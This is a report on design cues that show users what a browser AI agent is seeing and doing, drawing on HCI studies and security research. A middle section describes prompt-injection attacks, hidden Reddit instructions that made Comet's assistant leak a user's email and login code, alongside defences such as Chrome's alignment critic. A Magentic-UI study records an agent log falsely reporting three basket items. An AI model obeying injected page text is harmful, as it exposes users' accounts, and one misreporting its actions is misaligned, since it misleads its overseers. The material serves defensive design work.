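Hassib, Abdelmoteleb and Khamis (2020), in *Are my Apps Peeking?*, tested three signs that an app was using the phone's front camera: a coloured frame around the screen, a notification and a small camera preview. The signs appeared while 15 participants read articles. Participants rated the frame least interruptive and least annoying, but hardest to understand. Only the ratings for understanding differed significantly, with the notification rated easier to understand than the other two. All but one participant found added sounds annoying and would accept them only in some cases, such as when they weren't holding the phone.

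### The household order in four situations

How well a glow works depends on where the user is and what else is running.

**The user is on the shop's tab.** The glow hardly needs to attract attention here, since the user can see goods arriving in the basket. A steady glow is enough to show that the agent is adding them and to discourage the user from clicking at the same moment. It doesn't help the user tell a routine step from a mistake, and whether people who are watching catch mistakes is a separate question.

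When the user is writing in another tab, a glow inside the shop's page, like Comet's, is out of sight. Chrome's glow on the tab strip and the icons in Chrome and Edge remain visible, so the user can check at a glance whether the agent is still running. But these cues are a poor way to tell the user that the coffee has sold out. The browser needs to show a short message near the user's work, such as the alert Chrome shows at the top of the window when Gemini needs help. If the report is open in a separate word processor that covers the browser, this alert is hidden too, and the operating system has to show the message.

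**The user is away from the screen.** In the webcam study, people sat in front of the laptop, but only 5% noticed the light while they worked on paper. Someone in the kitchen won't see any visual cue. A sound may reach the next room, unless the computer is muted or has headphones plugged in, and a phone notification can reach the user anywhere. But either can go unnoticed, so the agent also has to wait for the user before any step it can't undo. While it waits, a "waiting for you" sign should stay on the screen so that the user doesn't return to a halted order and assume it is still in progress.

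Suppose the user is running five agents, and the other four are comparing train fares, filling in an expenses form, booking a dentist and collecting figures for the report. Five identical glows show that agents are active, but not which one needs help. If each glow changes state once every five minutes, the user sees an average of one change a minute and, as with the irrelevant emails, most of the changes require nothing from the user.

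One indicator for all five agents would work better. It could read "4 working, 1 needs you" and open the right tab when the user clicks it. It should prioritize the most urgent request, so a payment awaiting approval comes before a question about train seats. Older research offers little guidance on showing this many things at once. Of the 19 ambient systems that Pousman and Stasko reviewed, five displayed a single piece of information and eight displayed ten to twenty, while only a few fell in between.

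Gonzalez, the Chrome design manager whom Kursat interviewed, also prefers a single point of contact. She compares an agent to the general contractor on a house renovation, who answers to the owner for everyone else's work. She argues that dealing with one person is easier than dealing with twenty. Her example is about several agents that share one job. With five unrelated jobs, the user still needs to know which job a request is about, and a summary that hid this would make it harder to step in.

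### Constant or stronger with risk?

Designers can keep the cue the same throughout the agent's work or make it stronger as the stakes rise. A constant cue is easy to learn because it always means the agent is active here. It also causes few interruptions and doesn't depend on software that can judge risk. That independence matters because a cue based on the agent's own estimate of risk would be no more reliable than a status line the agent wrote.

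False alarms are another reason for restraint. Hassib and colleagues warn of a "crying wolf" problem, in which people who receive too many warnings begin to ignore them. If an amber glow appeared for every unfamiliar website, people would soon stop paying attention to it.

Colour has no fixed meaning, either. In the experiment by Matthews and colleagues, red meant that a window was still changing. In the phone study, it meant that an app was processing the camera's images. In Sidekick, the system that Chang and colleagues tested, it meant that errors had accumulated. Some users also can't reliably tell red from green. A change of colour therefore needs a label or a change of shape as well.

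One reason to use a stronger cue is the toolkit's principle that important information deserves more attention. Shape of AI suggests using colour, as the lights on GM's steering wheels do, to mark the moments when the user needs to intervene. Hassib and colleagues recommend a minimal sign, such as a frame, for general use and a more obtrusive one for sensitive situations. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* proposes "coordination curves", which plot how the user's involvement and the AI's prominence rise and fall over a task. Involvement is high while the user sets the goals, lower while the agent works, and high again at review.

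These are design recommendations, and Sidekick is the closest direct test of them. Its colour-changing window was associated with fewer errors, but the researchers had planted those errors, so the warnings could draw on a list of mistakes that a real shopping agent wouldn't have.

The evidence favours a cue that grows stronger, as long as the change is triggered by events that software can detect reliably. The program that carries out the agent's clicks can often detect that the agent has reached a payment page, needs a login or has made no progress for two minutes, but it can't reliably detect that the agent has misunderstood which coffee the user likes. The basic glow should therefore stay constant and mean only that the agent is active, and detectable events should add a further signal to it.

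In the household order, the glow would stay the same while the agent compares prices. If the coffee sells out, a short label would appear in the browser frame, followed by a sound or phone notification if the user doesn't respond. At the payment page, the agent would stop and request approval, whether or not anything had gone wrong earlier.

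## Showing what the agent sees

A user who notices the glow still has to work out what it means. The second goal that Shape of AI sets for shared vision cues is to show what the AI is seeing, and for an agent "seeing" can mean three different things:

- Access: what the agent may read, such as any page on the shop's website.
- Input: what the software actually sent to the AI model, such as a screenshot of the coffee page.
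- Influence: what affected the model's choice, such as a "Bestseller" label beside one of the coffees.

When an agent makes a mistake, the fix depends on whether it had access to the relevant information and whether the model received it. Suppose the agent buys an unfamiliar coffee, although the user's order history lists the usual brand. If the agent had no access to the history, the user needs to grant it. If it had access but the software never sent that page to the model, the user can tell the agent to open it. If the model received the page and still picked the bestseller, the user has to correct the choice. A glow around the shop's tab would look the same in all three cases, so the user couldn't tell from it which fix is needed.

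Such a glow shows, at most, that the agent has access. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* describes a cue made for this purpose, a glowing underline on each tab whose content the user is sharing with Gemini. The underline disappears when the user stops sharing. A separate icon marks a tab where Gemini is carrying out a task, so users can tell reading from acting.

The underline is still only a rough guide. Opening Gemini shares the current tab by default, so the underline can appear on a page that the user never chose to share. If the tab holds a Google Doc, Gemini may also fetch the whole document from the user's account, including parts that aren't available in the tab. The model can also receive less than the marked page, because software often leaves out parts of a page before sending it.

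### How an agent takes in a page

Screenshots, HTML and the accessibility tree each give the model a different version of the shop's page. The table is based mainly on Kulikowski and More's account.

| Form | What the model gets | What it can miss | What it can get that the user doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, colour, size and position | Where a button leads; very small controls; anything outside the picture | Text too faint for a person to read |
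| HTML | Text, and how the page's elements fit inside one another | How the finished page looks | Hidden text and programmers' comments |
| Accessibility tree | The role, name and state of each control | Colour and visual emphasis | Labels written for screen readers |

Each form has gaps, so agents combine them. For example, a web developer can use styling and code to turn a plain container into a working button. An agent that reads only the HTML may not recognise it as a button, while one with only a screenshot can find the button but not tell what it will do.

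Chrome's AI features can use a more elaborate version of the page. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome, and its *Annotated Page Content (APC)* explains how the browser converts a page into a tree of text, images, links and controls. The tree includes content that a user could reach by scrolling or searching, so the model may receive the delivery terms at the bottom of the shop's page while the user is looking at the top.

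The tree also lacks some of what the user can see. It leaves out video and anything a page draws on a canvas, including some maps and charts. For a photograph, it supplies a caption and a web address instead of the picture. If the words "whole beans" appear only on the bag in the photo, an agent that relies on the tree could order whole beans for someone who has no grinder.

Software can give an agent other inputs along with the accessibility tree. Chromium's data format (2023) has separate fields for a screenshot, the page's plain text, its accessibility tree and a PDF. A feature can fill only some of these fields, so two AI features in the same browser may receive different versions of the same page.

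Chromium deliberately removes passwords from the tree unless the user has made them visible on the page. In January 2026, its engineers reviewed *Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC* (2026), a change that would also keep card details out of screenshots. These omissions protect the user, but a glow around the whole payment page would suggest that the agent can read the card number.

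### When the same page looks different

A page can look empty to the user and still contain text for the agent. Kind (2025) demonstrated this in *The Browser Sensorium* with a page that shows visitors only a "not found" message. Kind put a poem in the page's HTML, hid it with styling and used a script to display the error message. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked from the rendered page, found the error message. Claude Code, a coding agent that read the HTML, found the poem.

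Someone watching Claude Code open this page would have had no reason to think it had read anything. A glow would have correctly marked the page, but the user still wouldn't have known about the poem.

Hidden text doesn't reach every agent. Chromium builds its tree from the browser's layout, so the tree omits text that the browser doesn't render. White text on a white background probably stays in, because the browser still renders it. Kind suggests that an agent with both the HTML and the rendered page could treat a mismatch between them as a warning.

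In Chrome, the agent may instead see less than the user. Many pages contain frames, which are smaller pages embedded from other websites, such as adverts or payment forms. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that lists, for each task, the sites Gemini may only read and the sites where it may also click and type. If a frame comes from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't show its content to the model.

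During the household order, the user might notice an advert for half-price coffee that never reaches the model. The user could reasonably assume that the agent had considered the offer and rejected it.

According to Parker, Chrome first shipped only part of this design, tracking just the sites where Gemini could both read and act. Google now says on its auto browse help page that Gemini restricts its activity to websites and actions relevant to the task. That description doesn't specify whether Chrome also keeps a list of read-only sites.

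The published code doesn't make clear what the model receives either. A comment in Chromium's data format describes a tree that includes content from all embedded frames, but DEJAN, a search-marketing firm that examined the code, reports that the software replaces a frame from another domain with a note of where it came from. For screenshots, Chromium has a setting that hides frames from other sites by default, but it belongs to a feature that Chrome may not have switched on for everyone. Users can't be expected to infer what the model receives from a glow when it is hard to work out even from the source code.

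Withholding frames from the agent is safer, but it makes the agent's choices harder for a watching user to follow. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's content under the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) warn that an agent able to read every frame can break this separation. A malicious page could embed a frame from the user's bank, then trick the agent into passing on what it reads there.

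The user and the agent may also see different things, because the model reasons about a screenshot that may be several seconds old. Su and colleagues cite delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones.

They also measured how often this makes an action stale, meaning valid when the model chose it but no longer so when the program carried it out. On 100 desktop tasks, 17.4% of an ordinary agent's steps involved a stale action. Adding NightWatch, their small screen-watching model, reduced the share to 8.3%.

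In one NightWatch example, an agent playing a colour-matching game chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, which would have landed on orange. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent chose again from the current screen. Without NightWatch, a person watching would have seen the agent click on orange and might have concluded that it had misunderstood the game.

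Many stale actions seem to do little lasting harm. The agent completed 68.0% of the desktop tasks with NightWatch and 66.3% without it. The benefit was larger on 49 web tasks with changing pages, where success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. The method can't help when a page changes faster than the model can produce an action.

The main danger for users is assuming that the agent has seen everything they have. Someone who sees a "Sold out" notice appear, for example, may not step in because they think the agent has seen it too. A live view could reduce this risk by showing the age of the agent's last screenshot, or a small copy of it beside the current page.

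### Instructions that the user doesn't notice

Attackers can exploit differences between what the user sees and what the agent sees. Google warns that malicious instructions on a page may be "hidden from you but visible to the AI agent". This is one form of prompt injection, and Brave's research on Comet shows how it can succeed even while the user is watching.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a test in which a Reddit comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it. When the user asked the assistant in the Comet browser to summarize the page, Comet sent the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. The assistant followed the hidden instructions. Without any further action from the user, it opened other sites, including the user's email, and posted the user's email address and a one-time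 login code in a reply on Reddit.

Comet's glow would have looked the same whether the agent was writing an honest summary or carrying out the theft. An attentive user might have noticed unexpected pages opening, but by then the agent was already following the attacker's instructions.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity in July 2025, and Perplexity introduced a first fix within two days. Chaikin and Sahib found that fix incomplete. A later one appeared to work, but after they published their findings in August, further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem.

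Working from screenshots doesn't remove the risk. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet also followed instructions written in faint blue on a yellow background. Only the software picked out the words, although the user was looking at the same image.

They found a different weakness in Fellou, another AI browser. It resisted hidden instructions to some extent but could follow visible ones, even when the user had only asked it to open the page. The model may treat text as a command when a person would read it as part of the website. So even if users could see the model's complete input, they would not know how it would respond.

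So watching the same page doesn't show a user what the agent sees. Paying closer attention can't solve this, because the page may look normal to the user until the agent acts.

### Protection that doesn't rely on watching

A cue doesn't have to catch hidden-text attacks by itself. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers treat all page content as untrusted, check the model's actions against the user's request, require the user's involvement in sensitive steps, and keep agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Makers now use several of these protections alongside the glow.

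In Chrome, a separate AI model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each action Gemini proposes. Parker explains that the critic receives only a description of the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic blocks it and Gemini has to plan again. After repeated failures, Gemini can return control to the user.

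The critic is harder to deceive because it receives less information, but this also limits what it can evaluate. It could reject an attempt to open the user's email during a coffee order. It would have more trouble detecting that the agent had picked the wrong coffee from a list it can't read.

Another layer is a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection while Gemini is planning, and can stop actions based on suspicious content. The site limits restrict where a deceived agent can go and where it can send data. A variant of the critic also has to approve a new site before Gemini can open it. Google tests these defences with automated attacks, though Parker gives no success rate.

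Anthropic does publish attack success rates for Claude, and they show that safeguards have improved greatly in a short time. The red-team attacks that rarely worked against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.5, and the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 reduced this only to 16.7%. With the current probes and action classifier, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-stakes situations.

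These percentages count only attacks that reached the model, so they do not measure the chance that an ordinary shopping trip goes wrong. They also cover only the attacks tested, and Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe defending against it as an arms race and worry most about systems that rely on a model's training for security. A firm limit on which sites the agent can visit still applies when the model has been deceived, which is why companies that use Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved domains.

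A security classifier is unlikely to flag an agent that overlooks the half-price offer or misses "whole beans" in a photograph, because the agent is neither under attack nor acting outside its task. Shared vision cues could give the user a better chance of spotting such mistakes by showing what the agent has taken in.

### Does showing another party's view help?

Experiments with people suggest that seeing where a partner is looking can help, at least when the task depends on dividing up a space. Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Coordinating cognition*, asked pairs of people in separate places to search for a letter O among many Qs. In one version, each person saw a cursor that marked where their partner was looking. These pairs were twice as fast as people searching alone. They were also faster than pairs who could see the cursors and also talk, because talking took time to coordinate.

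The result supports a quiet visual cue over a commentary, but the task suited the cue unusually well because each searcher only needed to know which areas the other had covered. In *Gazed and Confused*, D'Angelo and Gergle tested a similar cursor with 18 pairs who assembled a puzzle together. Pairs working remotely took an average of 232 seconds with the cursor and 223 seconds without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

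The cursor did change how people talked. They used more short phrases such as "that piece", because the cursor showed which one they meant. It also distracted some partners, because eye movements are jumpy. Even a slight error in the eye tracking could make a person appear to look at one piece while describing another. In one case, neither partner realised they had settled on different pieces.

A highlight that marks the wrong product could mislead an agent's user in the same way. D'Angelo and Gergle suggest showing gaze selectively, for instance when someone looks at an area for a long time. For the household order, the display would highlight the coffee that the agent is about to choose instead of every item it reads.

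A robot's limited vision is closer to the agent's situation. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak et al., 2025) uses Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera covers 54.4 degrees horizontally. People can see more than 180 degrees and tend to assume that a robot with a human-like face can too.

The researchers asked 41 people to build a model aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper, a robot. For each item, participants asked Pepper to hand it over if they thought the robot could see it, and otherwise said they would fetch it themselves. They wore headsets that added either one of four virtual markers or no marker to the scene.

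| Marker | Where it appeared | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% |
| Deeper eye sockets | On the robot's eyes | 85% |
| Small blocks | Beside the robot's eyes | 71% |
| Long panels | From the robot's head to the table | 81% |
| Blocks on the table | Among the parts and tools | 95% |

The blocks on the table worked best because they showed directly which objects were out of view. With blocks beside the eyes, people still had to project the angle onto the table. An icon on a browser tab has the same weakness, because it is separate from the content the agent may or may not have seen. A marker on the page itself would require less guesswork.

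People can also misread a cue's shape. The long panels were meant to block off the areas Pepper couldn't see, but some participants took them for beams of vision and reached the opposite conclusion. An outline around part of a web page could cause the same confusion, because users might not know whether it marks what the agent can read or what it must leave alone. A short label would make this clear.

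Without any marker, participants were wrong about a third of the time but still felt fairly sure of their answers. Average confidence ranged from 5.3 to 6.2 out of 7, with no clear difference between the markers. Users who misjudge what an agent can see may likewise feel no need to check, which is another reason to show the limits.

The study has limits. Each person tried only one of the two most extensive markers, always after the others, so practice may have contributed to the high scores. The table blocks took longer to interpret than the long panels (11.4 seconds versus 6.6). And a robot's field of view is a simple wedge of space, while an agent's input can include invisible labels and leave out a frame in the middle of the page.

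Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *PAGEGUIDE*. They built a browser extension that highlights the parts of a page that an AI bases its answer or action on. For maps and images, it draws boxes and arrows on a screenshot. In the experiment, 92 students used the tool to judge whether an agent's responses were right, sometimes with the highlights and sometimes without.

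Highlights raised the share of correct judgements from 65% to 77% and shortened the average check from 73 to 67 seconds. Participants also searched less with highlights, scrolling less and selecting far less text on single-page tasks. Without the highlights, 15% of participants said they couldn't confirm what the agent had done.

Highlights helped less when the agent's response was wrong, which is when checking matters most. Participants recognised wrong responses 70% of the time with highlights and 60% without, and highlights did not make them faster. Checking was their only task, so someone writing a report in another tab would probably miss more errors.

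These highlights are also the model's own account of its evidence. On multi-step tasks, only 47% of the evidence the model cited matched what human annotators had marked as relevant, and it found only 53% of what they had marked. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the evidence influenced the model's choice. The model might highlight a coffee's price per kilo, which is a sensible reason to choose it, when it actually chose the coffee because of its "Bestseller" label. A developer could test this by removing the label and repeating the task several times, but there isn't time to do that while the user waits.

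### Choosing a design

No single design covers access, input and influence, so the choice depends on what the user needs to know and when.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outline or underline on a tab | Access to that tab | Looks the same whatever the model received |
| Highlight on part of a page | Input, or the model's stated reasons | Can clutter the page or mark the wrong thing |
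| Saved screenshots | The visual input at each step | Omit text inputs; users usually look at them too late |
| Limits set by the user | Access, before the task begins | Protect the user only if software enforces them |

The program that prepares the model's input can accurately highlight everything it sent, but that might be almost all of a product page. A model can instead highlight a few details it selects as relevant, as Nguyen and colleagues' extension does, but the user has to trust its selection. The two kinds of highlight should look different, with labels such as "Read" and "Reason given".

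Saved screenshots are the best way to investigate a visual mistake, if the software keeps the exact images it sent to the model. A new screenshot of the page might show the half-price advert that Chrome had removed, or a "Sold out" notice that appeared a few seconds after the agent's screenshot. For agents that also read page code, the record also needs the text they read.

A detailed record helps users audit the agent, but it also creates a second copy of private information such as their messages, orders and addresses. Chromium advises developers not to keep page content beyond the user's immediate task without explicit consent. Users should be able to choose how long to keep the record.

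Of these designs, only limits set by the user take effect before the agent reads anything. Shape of AI argues that clear boundaries reassure people that the AI can't observe unrelated activity. That reassurance is justified only when the browser blocks access outside the boundary. A coloured outline that the agent can ignore would make users feel safer without protecting them.

For the household order, the user could limit the agent to the shop's website before starting. The browser would enforce the limit and underline the shop's tab. When the agent adds a coffee to the basket, a small highlight could mark the product details the agent gave as its reason. If the wrong coffee arrives, the user could open the saved input and check whether it ever included the order history.

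## Showing what the agent is doing

After the wrong coffee arrives, the user can learn why from a record of what the agent read. But to catch the mistake before the agent pays, the user needs to know what the agent is doing while it works. An interface can show this at four levels of detail.

| Level | What the user learns | Usual means | In the household order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | The agent is working | Glow, tab icon, animation | The shop's tab glows |
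| Step | Which part of the task it has reached | Label, checklist | "Choosing coffee" |
| Target | Which element it is acting on | Drawn cursor, highlight | An outline around one "Add to basket" button |
| Reason | Why it chose that action | Work log, written explanation | "Cheapest medium roast per kilo" |

When an agent orders coffee, a glow looks the same while the agent chooses the coffee and while it types in the delivery address. A step label distinguishes these steps but doesn't show that the agent is about to click the button beside the decaf. An outline around the button would show that, but not why the agent chose decaf.

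A live view does not fit into just one of these levels. It shows the page changing as the agent acts, but the user has to work out which step the changes belong to and guess why the agent made them.

### From animation to work log

An animation can show slightly more than a steady glow if it follows the agent's real actions. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco (2026) points out that people watching a looping spinner can't tell whether an agent is busy with something difficult or has crashed. An animation that pulsed each time the program carried out a click would stop pulsing if the agent got stuck.

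Yocco recommends that step labels include an action word, the specific item and any limit the agent is working within. "Searching" would become "Comparing ground coffees under £8". The extra detail helps users catch misunderstandings, since someone who wanted whole beans can object before the agent adds anything to the basket.

Yocco recommends showing low-stakes work as a single line of changing text at the edge of the application, and high-stakes work as a checklist of finished, current and pending steps. If a coffee order seems stuck, the user can see from the checklist that the agent is still trying to log in. The checklist has to change when the agent changes its plan. If the coffee sells out and the agent tries another shop, an outdated checklist would show progress through a plan the agent has abandoned.

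A cursor or highlight is more precise, but it helps only someone who is looking at the page, and it may last less than a second. Showing the highlight shortly before each click would give the user time to object but would slow the agent down. That delay makes more sense before a purchase than before every scroll.

The work log records information that the other displays don't retain. Parker describes one in Chrome that details each step while the agent works in a tab. An illustration shows the log in a panel for a T-shirt order, with the steps so far listed above the "Take over task" button. A user who notices a wrong step can take over from the same panel.

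### Detail against glanceability

People who use agents every day already struggle to read the logs, and longer logs take more effort. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 such users at a large technology company. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the logs illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it.

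The interviewees wanted something ambient that they could ignore. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent made without being told to. In their example, a user asks for a web tool to plan a shared meal, and the panel shows that the agent chose its own formula for the number of dishes. In an early version, whole cards appeared and disappeared, which drew attention. The final version keeps the cards in place and changes only the text inside them.

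In a test, 16 participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. The panel helped them notice gaps in their own instructions. It also made the work feel more mentally demanding, partly because they had to relate each suggestion to what the agent was doing. Sidecar includes a chat for trying out ideas, so the list of decisions may not account for all of the benefits. The researchers measured attention and experience, so it is unclear whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

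Designers can limit the effort by putting the detail behind a summary. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws three principles from earlier research: people should get an overview they can expand, they should be able to trace a failure to a particular step, and detail should be shown selectively because it takes attention. Yocco's version is a plain status line that expands into a technical log. Many people will never open the log, and developers have to remove security tokens and other secrets before showing it.

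The right amount of detail can also change with experience. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people using an in-car AI assistant, comparing a version that reported its planned steps and interim results with one that stayed silent until it had an answer. They recommend giving plenty of detail at first and less as the system proves reliable, with adjustments for the stakes. So the twentieth household order needs fewer labels than the first. But nineteen good orders from one shop are weak evidence that the agent will do well at another, so the detail should return when the agent does something new.

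### Cursors and labels as reconstructions

When an agent acts through a page's code, software adds a moving cursor only to illustrate the action for viewers, though the cursor looks like direct evidence of what the agent is doing.

Microsoft's *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer.playwright_controller*, a reference page for developers, documents a tool that lets agents operate web pages. An optional animation setting, off by default, creates a "fake cursor". The tool can move this cursor gradually between two points and draw a red box around the element that the agent is about to use. The tool finds each button by an identifier in the page, so the click doesn't depend on the cursor's movement.

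If the software places the cursor correctly, the end point is accurate, but the software invents the path. A user who sees the cursor move past the half-price coffee may think the agent considered the offer. The red box is a useful compromise between a moving cursor and Chrome's glow because it marks the target without showing a made-up path.

Step labels need even more care, since they often come from the agent's own account of its work. Three labels that sound alike can rest on quite different evidence:

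- "Adding the medium roast" describes what the agent intends, according to the agent.
- "Clicked 'Add to basket'" describes an action, which the program that carries out the clicks can record.
- "Basket: 3 items" describes an outcome, which software can read from the shop's page after the click.

Even the program's record of a click doesn't show that the click worked. The coffee may have sold out, or the shop may require the customer to choose a grind first. The label should therefore read "Clicked 'Add to basket'" until software has confirmed that the coffee is in the basket, and only then change to "Coffee added".

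### The Magentic-UI studies

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, describes a pizza order that shows how this can go wrong. The paper reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for supervising a computer-use agent (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). The system displays the agent's plan, a log of each action, summaries, a live view and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

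In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once while the agent was running. The table excludes attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A label that took its count from the cart would have exposed the error.

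The agent's mistakes in the aquarium task were harder to show, because the total could be wrong even if every click was correct. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

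In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and showed each one beside the full log. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, the "specification", was a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Tasks with the specification also took longest, averaging 525 seconds, compared with about 390 for each of the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

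People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The flowchart showed the process most prominently and had the worst results. Another participant worried that citations lead people to check only the path the agent took.

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four finished results with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the results were wrong.

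| Measure | Original | Redesigned | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements of all results | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely results spread. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. For two separate groups of results:

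g ≈ (difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n − 2) − 1))

Here n is the total number of results. In the first row of the table, the redesigned display saved 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect size is −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. The minus sign means people were faster. By the convention the researchers used, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

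The intervals are wide. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no real gain in speed, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The slight improvement in overall accuracy came entirely from the correct results, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the redesigned one. But the redesigned display made participants more confident about the errors they missed.

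The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's log, so a requirement wrongly logged as complete still got a tick. The tick made the agent's claim more convincing because it looked like an independent check.

Each study had only 12 participants, all from one kind of workplace, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger sample. The first study's failure rate is for an older agent and isn't a guide to current ones. The second and third studies used finished tasks, so they can't show whether people would have stopped a running agent in time. Participants in the third study could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, a more thorough check than someone writing a report would usually make. This may have narrowed the gap between the displays.

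### When a plausible reason persuades

Experiments on AI explanations also show the danger of a reasonable-looking process, although they used exam questions instead of agents on websites. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging them correctly.

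| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for traces. Seeing the full trace led people to accept more correct answers but barely changed the share of wrong answers they accepted. The groups were small, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

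More worryingly, when people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were right. Participants also rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument after the answer was given.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 559 people solved ten reasoning problems in the style of a law-school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw the full reasoning first, and others saw a summary beside the answer. The summaries raised trust without improving performance. This is a warning for agent interfaces, because designers would naturally put a short, fluent summary in a small panel.

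A reason such as "Chosen for its 12,000 good reviews" gives only the case for the agent's choice. Adding "not your usual brand" would give the user something to weigh against it. The experiment by Palod and colleagues modestly supports including both sides, though its participants didn't have to read them at a glance while doing other work.

### What fits in a small cue

A small cue works best for facts that people can take in quickly and software can check. Information that calls for judgement needs a fuller display.

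| Information | Best place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current step and target | Cue | "Choosing coffee", with an outline around the product |
| Result of an action | Cue, after software has checked the page | "Basket: 3 items, £21" |
| An assumption that could change the result | Short flag in the cue; explanation in a panel | "Assumed ground coffee" |
| Reasons for a choice | Panel, with points for and against | Cheaper per kilo, but not the usual brand |
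| What the agent couldn't find | Panel | No delivery date on the product page |
| Every action so far | Work log with screenshots | The full path from search to basket |

Assumptions are the hardest of these to place. Asking the user to approve each one would interrupt too often, but in the aquarium task a single estimated price spoiled the answer. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. A flag in the cue could alert the user that there are assumptions to review, without stopping the agent.

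Such a flag depends on software detecting that the agent has made an assumption. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, people wrote the lists of assumptions by hand. Sidecar uses an AI model to write them during the run, and a model can miss the assumption that matters most. An empty list may then falsely reassure the user. Two participants in the third study who saw few or no assumptions suspected that the list was incomplete.

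The information also has to remain available after the cue changes. Yocco's research with insurance underwriters describes people who click "Generate", switch to their email and judge the system by the final price. If they expect $500 to $600, they accept a quote of $550. If the quote is $900, they want to know why, but the explanation has disappeared with the progress bar, so they redo the quote by hand.

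Logging that explanation would help with the $900 quote, but a wrong quote of $550 would look normal, so nobody would open the log. The household order has the same problem, because the wrong coffee can cost about as much as the right one. Before the user approves the payment, the agent's panel should therefore list the products and mark any that differ from the last order, even if the total looks normal.

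## Signalling that the user can step in

Shape of AI's third goal for shared vision cues is to make clear that the user can intervene. This takes a working control and a sign that points to it, and a product can have either one without the other. For example, a user who spots decaf in the agent's basket needs to be able to stop the order and to know that they can.

### The control and its sign

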